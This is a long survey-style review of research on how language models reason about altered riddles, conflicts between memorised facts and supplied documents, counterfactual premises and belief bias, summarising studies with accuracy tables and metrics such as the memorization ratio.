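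The researchers also had a language model judge whether the early part of each answer took the puzzle's stated conditions into account. Qwen3-32B's answers did so 84% of the time with reasoning mode off and 96% with it on, even though accuracy fell by 30 points. The model usually picked up the changed detail, then reasoned its way back to the familiar solution. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary, which let it use the Fibonacci sequence from the original puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, took the conditions into account less often in reasoning mode (80%, down from 89%).

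These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest in the riddle study are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose makers have since released better ones. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tests some later models, but on puzzles in their original form, so it doesn't measure whether a model notices a changed detail. On its 89 riddles, GPT-6.1 scored 84.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 67.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2%. By comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 74.8% of the original riddles right in the study by Fascendini and colleagues. The difference suggests how much a riddle's fame can help, though the puzzles in *Puzzling-Bench* may simply be harder.

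### Whether the model is guessing what the asker meant

People usually ask riddles because there is a trick. Someone who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday may well have misremembered the riddle, and a helpful listener might give the famous answer, that the horse is named after a day of the week. On this view, a model that mentions the horse has read the question correctly and reasonably inferred that the person misremembered the riddle.

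Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that it is rational to expect a trick when nearly all questions of this form have one. They reply that, rational or not, the models do not check whether the content calls for a trick. But a model that registers "Monday" and treats it as a slip has checked the content. The difference also matters in practice, because a model that overlooks a changed word is unreliable in any unusual situation, while one that treats the word as a slip might only need to be told that the wording is intentional.

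The human results are partial evidence against the objection. People who read the same riddles seldom looked for a trick in the altered ones, so the riddle form alone doesn't make people look for one. However, the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so the results can't show how people would respond if they had memorized the original, as the models often had, and had more reason to suspect a mistake. The link between memory and errors doesn't settle the question either, because a model that has memorized a riddle well has more reason to treat a change as a mistake.

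Models sometimes treat a change as a mistake. Jang and colleagues list this as one of three recurring errors in reasoning models, along with piling up alternative interpretations and attending to only part of the instructions. In one case, a model dismissed the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Sometimes the suspicion is fair. In a puzzle from *PHANTOM RECALL*, three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the task is to find the probability that two of them collide. The official answer is zero, because they all go the same way. One model wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which gives the original puzzle's answer of 3/4. That reading is sensible, because nobody can pick randomly from one option.

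For 34 altered competition math problems, Jang and colleagues also told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that it had to follow the instructions as written. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to between 36% and 42.7%, depending on the wording. The size of the gain is uncertain with so few problems, but most of the errors remained, so mistaking the changes for typos probably explains only some of them.

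Another kind of test adds a supposedly irrelevant statement to school maths problems. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a 2026 re-test in which models did much worse with these statements. The drop almost disappeared when the researchers removed every problem in which the statement could reasonably affect the answer, so doubt about the asker's meaning seems to explain nearly all of it. Studies of altered riddles and puzzles need the same kind of check.

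But some answers are wrong on any reading of the puzzle. In another puzzle from Malek and colleagues, four people with supplies have to cross a river. The boat holds 100 kg in the original, so they need several trips, but 300 kg in the altered version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the new limit rather than treating it as a slip. It correctly worked out that everything together weighed 290 kg and stated that this was within the limit. It then claimed that they couldn't all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg", and answered that they needed five crossings.

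## Remembered facts against stated facts

A model that gives the familiar answer to a changed riddle is repeating a text it has memorized. Researchers have more often studied memory for single facts, such as who directed a film, by giving a model a document that contradicts the fact. In 2021 models seemed to keep answering from memory, and by 2023 they seemed to follow almost any document. These studies differed in how the documents were written and in the tasks they used, and both affect whether a model answers from memory or from the document.

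### Swapping the answer in a passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts by editing passages automatically. They took questions whose answer was a name, date or number, each paired with a passage containing the answer, and replaced every mention of that answer with something else, usually of the same kind. In one passage, the United States declares war on Germany in April 1917, and the edit changed Germany to Taiwan. When asked who the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

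They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. After the edit, it could give the original answer, the substitute or something else. The *memorization ratio* leaves out the "something else" answers:

memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly from the original passages. After the edits, it gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 45 times and something else 35 times. The ratio is 20 ÷ (20 + 45), or about 31%. Because the ratio leaves out the 35 other answers, a low ratio doesn't mean that a model read the passages well. For example, one model read that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" (it really means "the crazy chicken") but answered "the oiled bird".

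The main model was Google's T5, which the researchers trained further on questions that people had typed into a search engine. Its ratio was 29.5% on questions from that training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred there, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. So T5 gave remembered answers over stated ones mostly when the remembered answers had appeared in its recent training. This is a narrower finding than a general preference for knowledge of the world over a document. On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest version to at least 50% in the largest. It also rose when the passages used in training were less relevant, presumably because the model had then learned to rely on passages less.

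Longpre and colleagues also made some deliberately absurd swaps. In one, the United Nations replaces Saint Peter as the guard at the gates of heaven. When they replaced a date or number with a name, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. That may be the right response to an obviously corrupt passage.

### Coherent documents and mixed evidence

Replacing the answer in a text with a sensible alternative can still leave clues to the original. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". ChatGPT still named Washington as the capital after reading it. They therefore had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a wrong answer instead of editing existing text.

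The researchers tested eight models from 2023. Each model first answered a question from memory and wrote a passage explaining its answer. The researchers kept the question only if the model gave the same answer after reading its own passage. They then showed the model different mixtures of supporting and contrary passages and asked it to choose its original answer, the contrary answer or "uncertain". The table gives the memorization ratio in percent for five of the models, on questions about people, places and works.

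| | Two contrary passages | Two contrary, one supporting | One of each | Two of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 75.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 56.8 | 53.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6 | 34.6 | 58.4 | 65.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 |

The models nearly always changed their earlier answer when every passage they read contradicted it. They often kept it when a single passage supported it, and GPT-4 did so in half of the cases even when two of the three passages contradicted it.

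Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the figures for one passage of each kind don't establish a bias. Two equally strong passages cancel out, so a model should choose the answer it favoured before reading them. ChatGPT's 43% is therefore, if anything, low. The last column is better evidence of a bias. A second passage on each side shouldn't change the balance, yet the ratio rose in seven of the eight models. However, people wrote some of the added passages, and these may have been stronger than the ones ChatGPT made up.

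The order of the passages could matter more than their content. Llama 2 7B kept its earlier answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 82.8% when it came last. GPT-4's rate changed by less than two percentage points.

### Plausibility and confidence

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) adds that models accept a document less often as its stated value becomes less plausible and as their confidence in their own answer rises. Both results fit the odds formula, since implausibility and confidence each raise the starting odds against the document's answer.

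The models also differed in how well they distinguished correct documents from incorrect ones. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, the rate of adopting the document's answer was 60.8% for GPT-4o, 49% for Gemini 1.5, 40.1% for Claude Sonnet and 31.3% for Claude Opus. Claude Opus therefore accepted false corrections about half as often as GPT-4o, but both models switched to the document's answer about 90% of the time when the document was right and their own answer was wrong.

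### Persuasion and susceptibility

A count of final answers misses any change too small to alter the top answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) defines two scores that use the probabilities of all possible answers. The *persuasion score* belongs to a context and measures how far it moves the model's answers to a given question:

persuasion score = sum over all answers of p(answer, with this context) × ln [p(answer, with this context) ÷ p(answer, on average)]

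The average covers the contexts that might come before the question, so it isn't quite the same as the no-context baseline. Suppose that on average a model gives Paris a 90% probability of being the capital of France and London 10%, and that a document reverses these figures. The score is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln (1/9), or about 1.76 *nats* (units of information based on natural logarithms). A document that leaves the probabilities unchanged scores zero.

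The *susceptibility score* for a question about a particular entity, such as France, is the average persuasion score over all the contexts. It equals the mutual information between context and answer. If a model answers "Paris" with the same probability whatever it reads, its susceptibility on that question is zero. The paper links persuasion to how assertively a context states its claim, and susceptibility to how familiar the entity is from training.

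The persuasion score ignores direction. A document arguing for London that makes the model answer "Rome" would score just as high as one that makes it answer "London". *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) corrects this with a *targeted persuasion score*, which measures how much closer the context brings the model's probabilities to a chosen target, such as 100% probability on "London".

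### What the task requires

In most of these experiments the model was supposed to answer from the document. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts the same and changed the task. Before giving a model a passage, they asked it in several wordings whether each of two answers was correct, and kept the question only if the model consistently accepted one and rejected the other. The passage then either supported the accepted answer or contradicted it, plausibly or implausibly. One question was about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model attributed them to a boulder, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

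The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024. The first row gives word overlap with an acceptable sentence, and the other two give accuracy in percent.

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | The same, with an explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Answer only from the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
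| Answer only from memory | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |

Contradictions did no harm when the model only had to copy a sentence, some harm when it had to answer from the passage, and much more when it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, also had trouble ignoring the passage. When it had to answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with the remembered fact, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one.

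All six models were better at ignoring implausible passages than plausible ones. When the task was to follow the passage, plausibility had no consistent effect. Qwen2.5-14B followed implausible passages much less often than plausible ones, but Mistral-7B followed them more often (38.2% against 28.5%). In the abstract of the July 2026 version, the researchers therefore link the damage to the task's need for knowledge "rather than conflict plausibility alone".

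The explanation in the table's fourth column is text the researchers added to the passage to argue for the passage's answer over the model's. It made four of the five open models better at answering from the passage and all five worse at answering from memory. Repeating the original passage to the same length helped about as much or more with answering from the passage, and did less harm to answering from memory. Every model had to write its own explanation before choosing an option, so the study can't show what difference that makes.

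Some tasks called for both answers. After a plausible contradiction, the five open models chose exactly the right pair of options 0% to 2.1% of the time, depending on the model.

In a side experiment, Sun and colleagues tested three strengths of instruction, from "try to" to "you MUST", and report that the overall pattern held at each one. But at all three, Mistral-7B answered from the passage more accurately when the passage contradicted its belief than when the passage agreed, which is the reverse of the main result. With neutral wording, for example, its accuracy was 57.5% when the passage contradicted its belief and 44.8% when it agreed.

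### One document, a prior commitment or an instruction

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tries to reconcile the earlier findings by sorting experiments into three regimes. If a model sees a single document and nothing brings up its own answer, whether it accepts the document should depend mainly on how coherent the document is. If the model's own answer has also been brought up, for example because the model has just given it, acceptance should depend mainly on how well the model knows the fact. If the task specifies which source to use, that instruction should determine which answer the model gives.

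The tests used 450 questions, divided into three groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each question followed a one-sentence statement that gave a false answer. In the second situation, the model's own answer also appeared earlier in the conversation. In the third, 100 of the questions came with an instruction to use only the document or only the model's own knowledge. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models adopted the false answer.

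| | Statement alone, obscure subject | Statement alone, famous subject | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous | Told to use the document | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 100.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 100.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 100.0 | 70.8 |
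| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 100.0 | 50.6 |

The instruction had by far the largest effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted nearly every false statement by default, even after giving its own answer, but seldom did so when told to rely on its own knowledge. Its usual deference therefore doesn't mean it had lost the remembered answer or couldn't use it. The two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, followed that instruction much less reliably.

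The high rates for a statement alone are harder to interpret. A user who says who directed a film and then immediately asks who directed it may seem to want the statement repeated. Also, without a statement, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the false statements did not contradict anything the models remembered correctly.

Jeripity Venkata also found that the resistance depended on how the model's answer was presented in the conversation. When the user's message reported the answer ("You said ..."), GPT-5.5 still adopted 98.2% of the false statements. When the answer appeared as the model's own earlier turn, the figure fell to 84%. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the structure of the conversation alone, but the second prompt also contained the words "New source disagrees", which could have made the model less likely to accept the statement.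 These tests don't check whether coherence matters in the first regime, because every document was a single plain sentence. That part of the theory rests on comparing Longpre and colleagues with Xie and colleagues, who used different models and questions.

### Recent events and a test that can be renewed

Tests of remembered facts go out of date as newer models learn more. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) addresses this by grouping its questions by the date of the events they concern. Of the 3,629 questions, 1,827 are about events from January 2020 to April 2024, which the tested models could have learned about. The other 1,802 are about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the models' *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which their training text ends. Each question comes with a true passage, a false one and one that doesn't contain the answer.

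Researchers renew the test by keeping the old questions and passages and adding events from later months. A new generation of models may remember events that were too recent for the previous one, so the same false passage can test both. Each new model also answers all the questions without a passage, because an event's date doesn't show whether a particular model knows about it. Lai and Huang recommend reporting results for old and new events separately, since they may differ in difficulty.

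They compared two main prompts. In one, they asked the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge to give the answer it believed to be correct. In the other, they asked it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to base its answer primarily on the passage. The table shows the percentage of cases in which models adopted the false passage's answer.

| | Older events, own judgment | Older events, check the passage | Recent events, own judgment | Recent events, check the passage |
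|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 80.5 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 93.4 | 89.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 94.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6 | 60.9 |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe the systems of late 2026. But they show how much it mattered whether a model knew about the event. With the first prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the false answers about older events and 92% of those about recent events, which models seldom knew anything about.

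Models did worse on older events when the prompt asked them to check the passage. o4-mini was asked whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020 and given a false passage naming Julian Castro. It rejected the passage under the first prompt but accepted it under the second, which asked for the check. Checking for relevance and consistency doesn't catch a well-written false passage, and the instruction to rely on the passage then led the model to go against what it correctly remembered. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages also fell, from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer.

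Lai and Huang tried to separate the effects of the two parts of the prompt using 902 recent questions. Telling the models to prefer the passage, without any check, made all five models they compared adopt false answers more often. The prompt that included a check led to somewhat fewer false answers than the one without it. The prompts differed in other wording too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either part. Gemini 3 Flash also both wrote the passages and graded the answers, and no person reviewed the grades.

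Whether a model is wrong to adopt the passage's answer depends on the purpose of the test. Lai and Huang count it as a mistake. They describe the counterfactual items in *FaithEval*, a 2025 test by Ming and colleagues, as rewarding a model for following the passage even when the passage contradicts what is known about the world, as with the moon made of marshmallows in the paper's title. A model that always repeated the passage would get a perfect score on those items and the lowest possible score on the false passages in *FutureBench*.

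### Writing sentences from false data

The conflict between remembered and stated facts seems to matter very little when a model is asked to turn data into sentences, a task that, unlike a question, does not call for the model's own answer. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models short records about Czech and Slovak people, places and events. Some records were true, some were false because a program had swapped names, places or dates between them, and some used invented names. The models wrote up the records in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, and another model, Kimi K3, scored the sentences from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the record.

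Kimi K3 gave sentences from true records an average score of 4.49 and those from false records 4.44, a drop of 0.049 before rounding. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, put the drop at 0.177. Kimi K3 is more credible because its agreement with human scores was 0.711 on 108 texts that the researchers had set aside for checking, compared with 0.350 for DeepSeek, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But even Kimi K3 scored sentences from true records higher than people did, by more than the drop it measured, so the true effect could be zero.

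Sun and colleagues had run into a similar problem when they used GPT-4o to grade answers. One passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o marked an answer that faithfully followed the passage as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. So when a model does the grading, a conflict between fact and context can affect the grade as well as the answer.

One explanation for the small drop is that the models didn't detect the falsehoods. When asked to sort the records into true, false and invented, the best model was right only 54.2% of the time. But this can't fully explain the small drop for the two largest models, whose sentences scored 4.92 when they had classified the record as false and 4.94 when they had classified it as true. Models sometimes openly corrected a false record. For example, Llama 4 Scout received a record dating the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and wrote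 the real date, 1620.

### The wording of the statement and the question

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested 19 ways of expressing the same false claim, such as that London is the capital of France. They used 3,462 facts and analysed 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. To guard against answer bias, they counted a model as following the claim only if it said yes to London and no to Paris in separate questions. They also excluded any fact that a model got wrong without the claim.

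Averaged over the models, claims were more effective than chance would predict when they were phrased as commands ("Remember that ..."), suppositions, appeals to authority or emotional appeals, or when they used formal language or language for a small child. They were less effective when they were tentative, were phrased as questions, reported somebody else's belief or appeared in a counterfactual.

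A competent reader would produce much of the same ranking. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't assert that London is the capital, so a model that still answers "Paris" has understood it. After "Suppose London is the capital of France", the appropriate answer is "London". The success of child-directed language is harder to justify, since "Okay sweetie" provides no evidence about France.

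The wording of the question can matter even more. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital in different ways. In Qwen3-14B, the share of remembered answers differed by up to 95 percentage points between a plain question and an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of ...". A result from a single wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

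Unrelated text between the false statement and the question also had large effects. In Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, about 128 tokens on plant cells raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, similar filler lowered that share by as much as 39 percentage points. Replacing the bare statement with a coherent passage that elaborated on it made all 31 models more likely to follow it, in line with what Xie and colleagues had found.

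Fouilhé and colleagues also tested whether models are more likely to give a remembered fact instead of the stated one when it is about a country that people mention often. This was true of 17 of the 31 models, but Qwen3-32B showed no such relation, possibly because it was trained on so much text that it learned even the rarer capitals thoroughly. Some small models never gave a book's real author after a false statement, but they couldn't name the author without the statement either, so this doesn't necessarily mean they followed the context.

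### From facts to common assumptions

Text-davinci-003 did little better than guessing on the stories that break an assumption, such as the one about John's soup. The findings on factual contradictions would seem to suggest that models can handle this story easily, since it contradicts no remembered fact and John's taste is plausible enough. The most similar cases in the factual tests support that expectation. Models adopted most statements about events after their cutoff, and Kochelka and colleagues measured a drop of only 0.03 points for records about invented people and places.

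The models' age and the task may each explain part of the difference. A model can copy the wrong director's name from a document, but it has to work out the answer about John's soup. Sun and colleagues found that contradiction didn't impair copying but somewhat impaired answering from a passage, which often takes paraphrase or inference. Xie and colleagues also asked true-or-false questions that required several steps of reasoning. After two contrary passages, seven of the eight models kept their earlier answer more often on these than on the simple factual questions. The rates were 13% and 8.9% for GPT-4, and 44.9% and 1.7% for Vicuna-7B. The two sets also differed in subject and answer format, so the extra reasoning may not be the cause.

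Common sense itself may be hard to correct. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model had stuck to its earlier answer despite a coherent contrary passage. Most involved common sense that was hard to override or a passage that didn't directly contradict the answer. The soup story arguably has both features. However, 50 failures chosen for inspection don't show how often models fail on such material.

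The standard methods also leave out cases like John's by design. Du and colleagues discarded facts that a new statement might not rule out. For example, Benjamin Franklin was a politician, a scientist and an author, and telling a model that he was a dentist doesn't contradict any of these. John's taste doesn't contradict the assumption about soup either, so a memorization ratio for the soup story would have to be defined with the usual answer to the question in place of a remembered fact.

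Such a ratio would still combine two different failures. A model might disregard the statement about John's taste, or accept it but still assume the usual taste when working out whether he will enjoy his dinner. Asking both how John likes his soup and whether he will like it now, after the same story, would separate these failures. A model that answers only the first question correctly has accepted what the story states but failed to reason from it.

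## Reasoning from an unusual premise

To reason from an unusual premise, a model has to treat the premise as true, keep using ordinary facts about everything else, and draw conclusions from both over several steps. For example, if John likes his soup cold, the model has to combine this with the fact that soup cools when left standing for an hour. The model can fail by ignoring the premise or by applying it to things it does not affect.

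### If Paris were in Italy

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) use the question "If Paris were in Italy, where would the Eiffel Tower stand?" to separate the ability to set aside a remembered fact from the ability to recall one. A model has presumably stored that the tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France. The premise replaces only the second fact, so the model has to set that one aside and still recall the first to reach the correct answer, Italy.

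The same reasoning applies to other facts. The Louvre would be in Italy and France would need another capital, but the tower would still be an iron structure and Berlin would still be in Germany. Some facts depend on how one imagines the change. Yamin and colleagues treat the language of Paris as changing with the country, but if the border had moved only last week, Parisians would still speak French.

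The question about the tower is an imperfect test, because a model can get it right by repeating the country named in the premise. A second question from the paper exposes this shortcut: if New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? The correct answer is France, since the premise is irrelevant, but a model that repeats the country in the premise answers Canada.

### Ignoring the premise and following it too far

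In each prompt of their main experiment, Yamin and colleagues told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes/no question about whether some event causes a further one. The assumption could relate to the model's parametric knowledge in four ways. The accuracies below are for GPT-4o and for GPT-5 in reasoning mode, and guessing would give 50%.

| The assumption | Example | Question | Accuracy |
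|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does it cause damage to infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does it promote the growth of cacti? | near 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | high, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

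Timmy's case is most like John's, since the premise is an odd fact about one person and the rest is common knowledge. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a model has some difficulty using even this premise, because it conflicts with a weak prior that rain does not make children eat vegetables. When they trained GPT-4o further on 160 examples with written-out reasoning, its accuracy on such questions rose to about 90%, but it improved only slightly on the contradictions.

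The paper describes the main failure as ignoring the premise and falling back on stored facts. If every contradiction reversed the usual answer, a model that always did this would score close to zero. The score was near 50%, so the answers seem to have drawn sometimes on the premise and sometimes on stored facts. Some questions may also lack a clear answer. For example, someone who accepts that rain expands deserts could still think that too much rain rots cacti. A language model generated the chains of events, and the paper reports no human scores, so it is hard to say how much of the failure is due to the questions.

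The opposite failure, following the premise too far, appeared mainly in small networks that the researchers trained from scratch. These networks first learned a set of made-up entities, the links between them, and how to combine two links into a conclusion. The researchers then trained them further on questions with a premise that replaced one link. In equal shares of these questions, the premise changed the first link, changed the second, or was irrelevant to the question.

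The networks quickly learned to repeat the entity named in the premise, which gives the right answer whenever the premise changes the second link, as in the question about Paris and Italy. But they never did well on questions with an irrelevant premise, even though a third of their training examples had one. They repeated the premise's entity there too, in effect answering that the Eiffel Tower is in Canada. General forgetting does not explain the failure, because the same networks learned another new task, writing out the steps between two ordinary facts, with 100% accuracy. When the researchers mixed hypothetical questions into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest of the three kinds of question.

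Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference between these networks and commercial models to the commercial models' later training, which rewards factual answers. They did not test this explanation, but they did find that further training made Llama 3.1 8B less accurate when the premise was irrelevant.

### Longer chains of strange premises

The chains in that study have only one or two steps. Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD*, varied the number from one to five. They started with multiple-choice questions about common sense, such as where someone leaving the planet ends up first (outer space), and added statements that imply one of the answers. They built the statements as follows:

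1. They wrote a sentence that can separate the answers. Here it is "X appears near the planet", with or without "not".
2. A program extended the sentence into a chain, using everyday relations such as being part of something or causing it. It allowed only combinations that support a conclusion. If X is part of Y, and Y appears near the planet, then X does too.
3. The program copied the chain for every answer choice, so that a model could not simply pick the one answer that the statements mention.
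4. It filled the gaps with things that a large database of common-sense facts does not connect. Outer space became part of a watch, and "pay debts", one of the wrong answers, became part of a forest.
5. It added "not" to all the chains but one. If only the watch appears near the planet, the statements imply the usual answer. If only the forest does, they imply "pay debts".

The two versions of a question therefore differ only in where "not" appears, much as the two soup stories differ by one word. Both versions contain equally strange statements, but the answer that follows is strange in only one of them.

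The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, all from the spring of 2024. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of steps grew, whether the statements implied a usual or an unusual answer. It was always lower for unusual answers, and soon fell below the level of guessing. As in the test about the key box and the monitor, scores that low suggest that the models were favouring the usual answer. Adding irrelevant statements reduced accuracy much less than adding steps.

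These questions are very artificial. It is not obvious that a traveller must end up at whatever is near the planet, or that "pay debts" can be a place. Roewer-Després and colleagues did not test people, and they expect crowd workers would do badly in the time they usually get. They argue that the rules of construction guarantee a right answer, and that any flaws affect both versions equally. The claim about flaws seems too strong. A doubtful step does no harm when the statements lead to the usual answer, because the model would probably have given that answer anyway, but the model has to accept the step to reach "pay debts". Some of the gap may therefore come from models reasonably declining to draw a weak conclusion.

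### Questions about fictional worlds

Models do far better when a long, coherent text supplies the unusual rules. *KOR-Bench*, by Ma, Du and colleagues (2024), includes 250 multiple-choice questions about 25 worlds taken from anime, television, films and games. Each world has a description averaging about 4,600 characters, and the researchers wrote every question so that the right answer differs from the real-world one. They also recorded the share of questions on which each model chose the real-world answer. The last column below is that share divided by the model's total share of wrong answers.

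| | Right (%) | Real-world answer (%) | Real-world answers among the wrong ones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, reasoning model | 92.8 | 5.2 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 4.8 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.2 | 6.0 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 87.6 | 9.2 | 74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.2 | 8.4 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 36.8 | 14.0 | 22 |

Ma and colleagues point out that models give fewer real-world answers as they improve. However, these answers make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Of o1-preview's 18 wrong answers, 13 were right in the real world, while most of the tiny Qwen model's errors were of other kinds. So the best models of 2024 seldom confused a fictional world with the real one, but when they made a mistake, this was usually the reason. The published results for this task don't include later models.

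Asking the models to look for their own mistakes also helped. In the first round of a follow-up with 16 models, they corrected 44% of their errors on the fictional worlds, the highest rate of any task in the collection.

GPT-4o scored 92% here but close to 50% on the contradicted causes. One important difference among many between the tests is what the model has to supply. A description of a fictional world contains most of what a reader needs, and Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores to "literal reasoning". The question about Paris gives only the premise, so the model has to remember where the tower is. *CRiT-QA* (2026) describes a third kind of test, which keeps an ordinary multi-step question but replaces every fact needed to answer it. The model then has to reason from unusual facts but does not have to decide which of its own memories still apply.

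Models may also reason better about a changed past than about an event that interrupts the usual course of things. *Com²* (Xiong, Ding et al., 2025) tested both with multiple-choice questions about long-term outcomes. GPT-4o answered 68.8% correctly when a past event had turned out differently, and 32.2% when a sudden event broke a familiar chain of causes. The second figure is hard to trust because all 16 models scored between 24% and 34% on those questions, and GPT-4o beat a model with one billion parameters by only eight points. So little difference between such unequal models suggests that many of the official answers may be wrong or arbitrary. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions. The people who checked them scored 92% overall, but they could see the causal diagrams behind the questions, and the models could not.

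### Believable conclusions

A person can also reason badly because the conclusion of an argument sounds right. Consider two arguments:

- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A valid argument with a false premise can conclude that whales walk, and an invalid argument can conclude, correctly, that roses are flowers. *Belief bias* is the tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, regardless of validity. Psychologists documented it in people decades ago, and Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models show similar effects. In 2023, Wu and colleagues' *Reasoning or Reciting?* altered the rules of familiar tasks, for instance by asking for sums in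 base 9, and found that models did worse than under the usual rules. Much of the later work on unusual premises builds on these two papers. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that researchers have since found belief bias in several other kinds of logical inference.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 short arguments. On average, models were 10.8 points more accurate when logic and belief agreed (a valid argument with a believable conclusion, or an invalid one with an unbelievable conclusion) than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points in the best models and reached 46.9 points in a weak one.

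However, their way of sorting the arguments mixes belief bias with a bias toward one answer. Half of the arguments use invented words, such as "some zimons are not glorps", and the researchers count these conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that logic and belief agree in 18 valid and 64 invalid arguments, and conflict in 58 valid and 20 invalid ones. A program that always answers "incorrect" would score 78% where logic and belief agree and 26% where they conflict, a gap of 52 points, which is larger than any in the study. The large gaps in weak models could therefore come mostly from a habit of rejecting arguments. The small gaps in the best models are better evidence, since they leave little room for either bias.

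A balanced set of arguments avoids the problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that used 960 arguments, divided equally among the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. The competition lowered a system's score if believability affected its accuracy.

### Step-by-step reasoning and surprising findings

Writing out the steps of an argument might help a model notice that the usual answer does not follow. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested this with 40 findings from economics and social science. These cases contain no invented premise, but the true result conflicts with expectations. For example, when a daycare centre started fining parents who came late, more of them came late.

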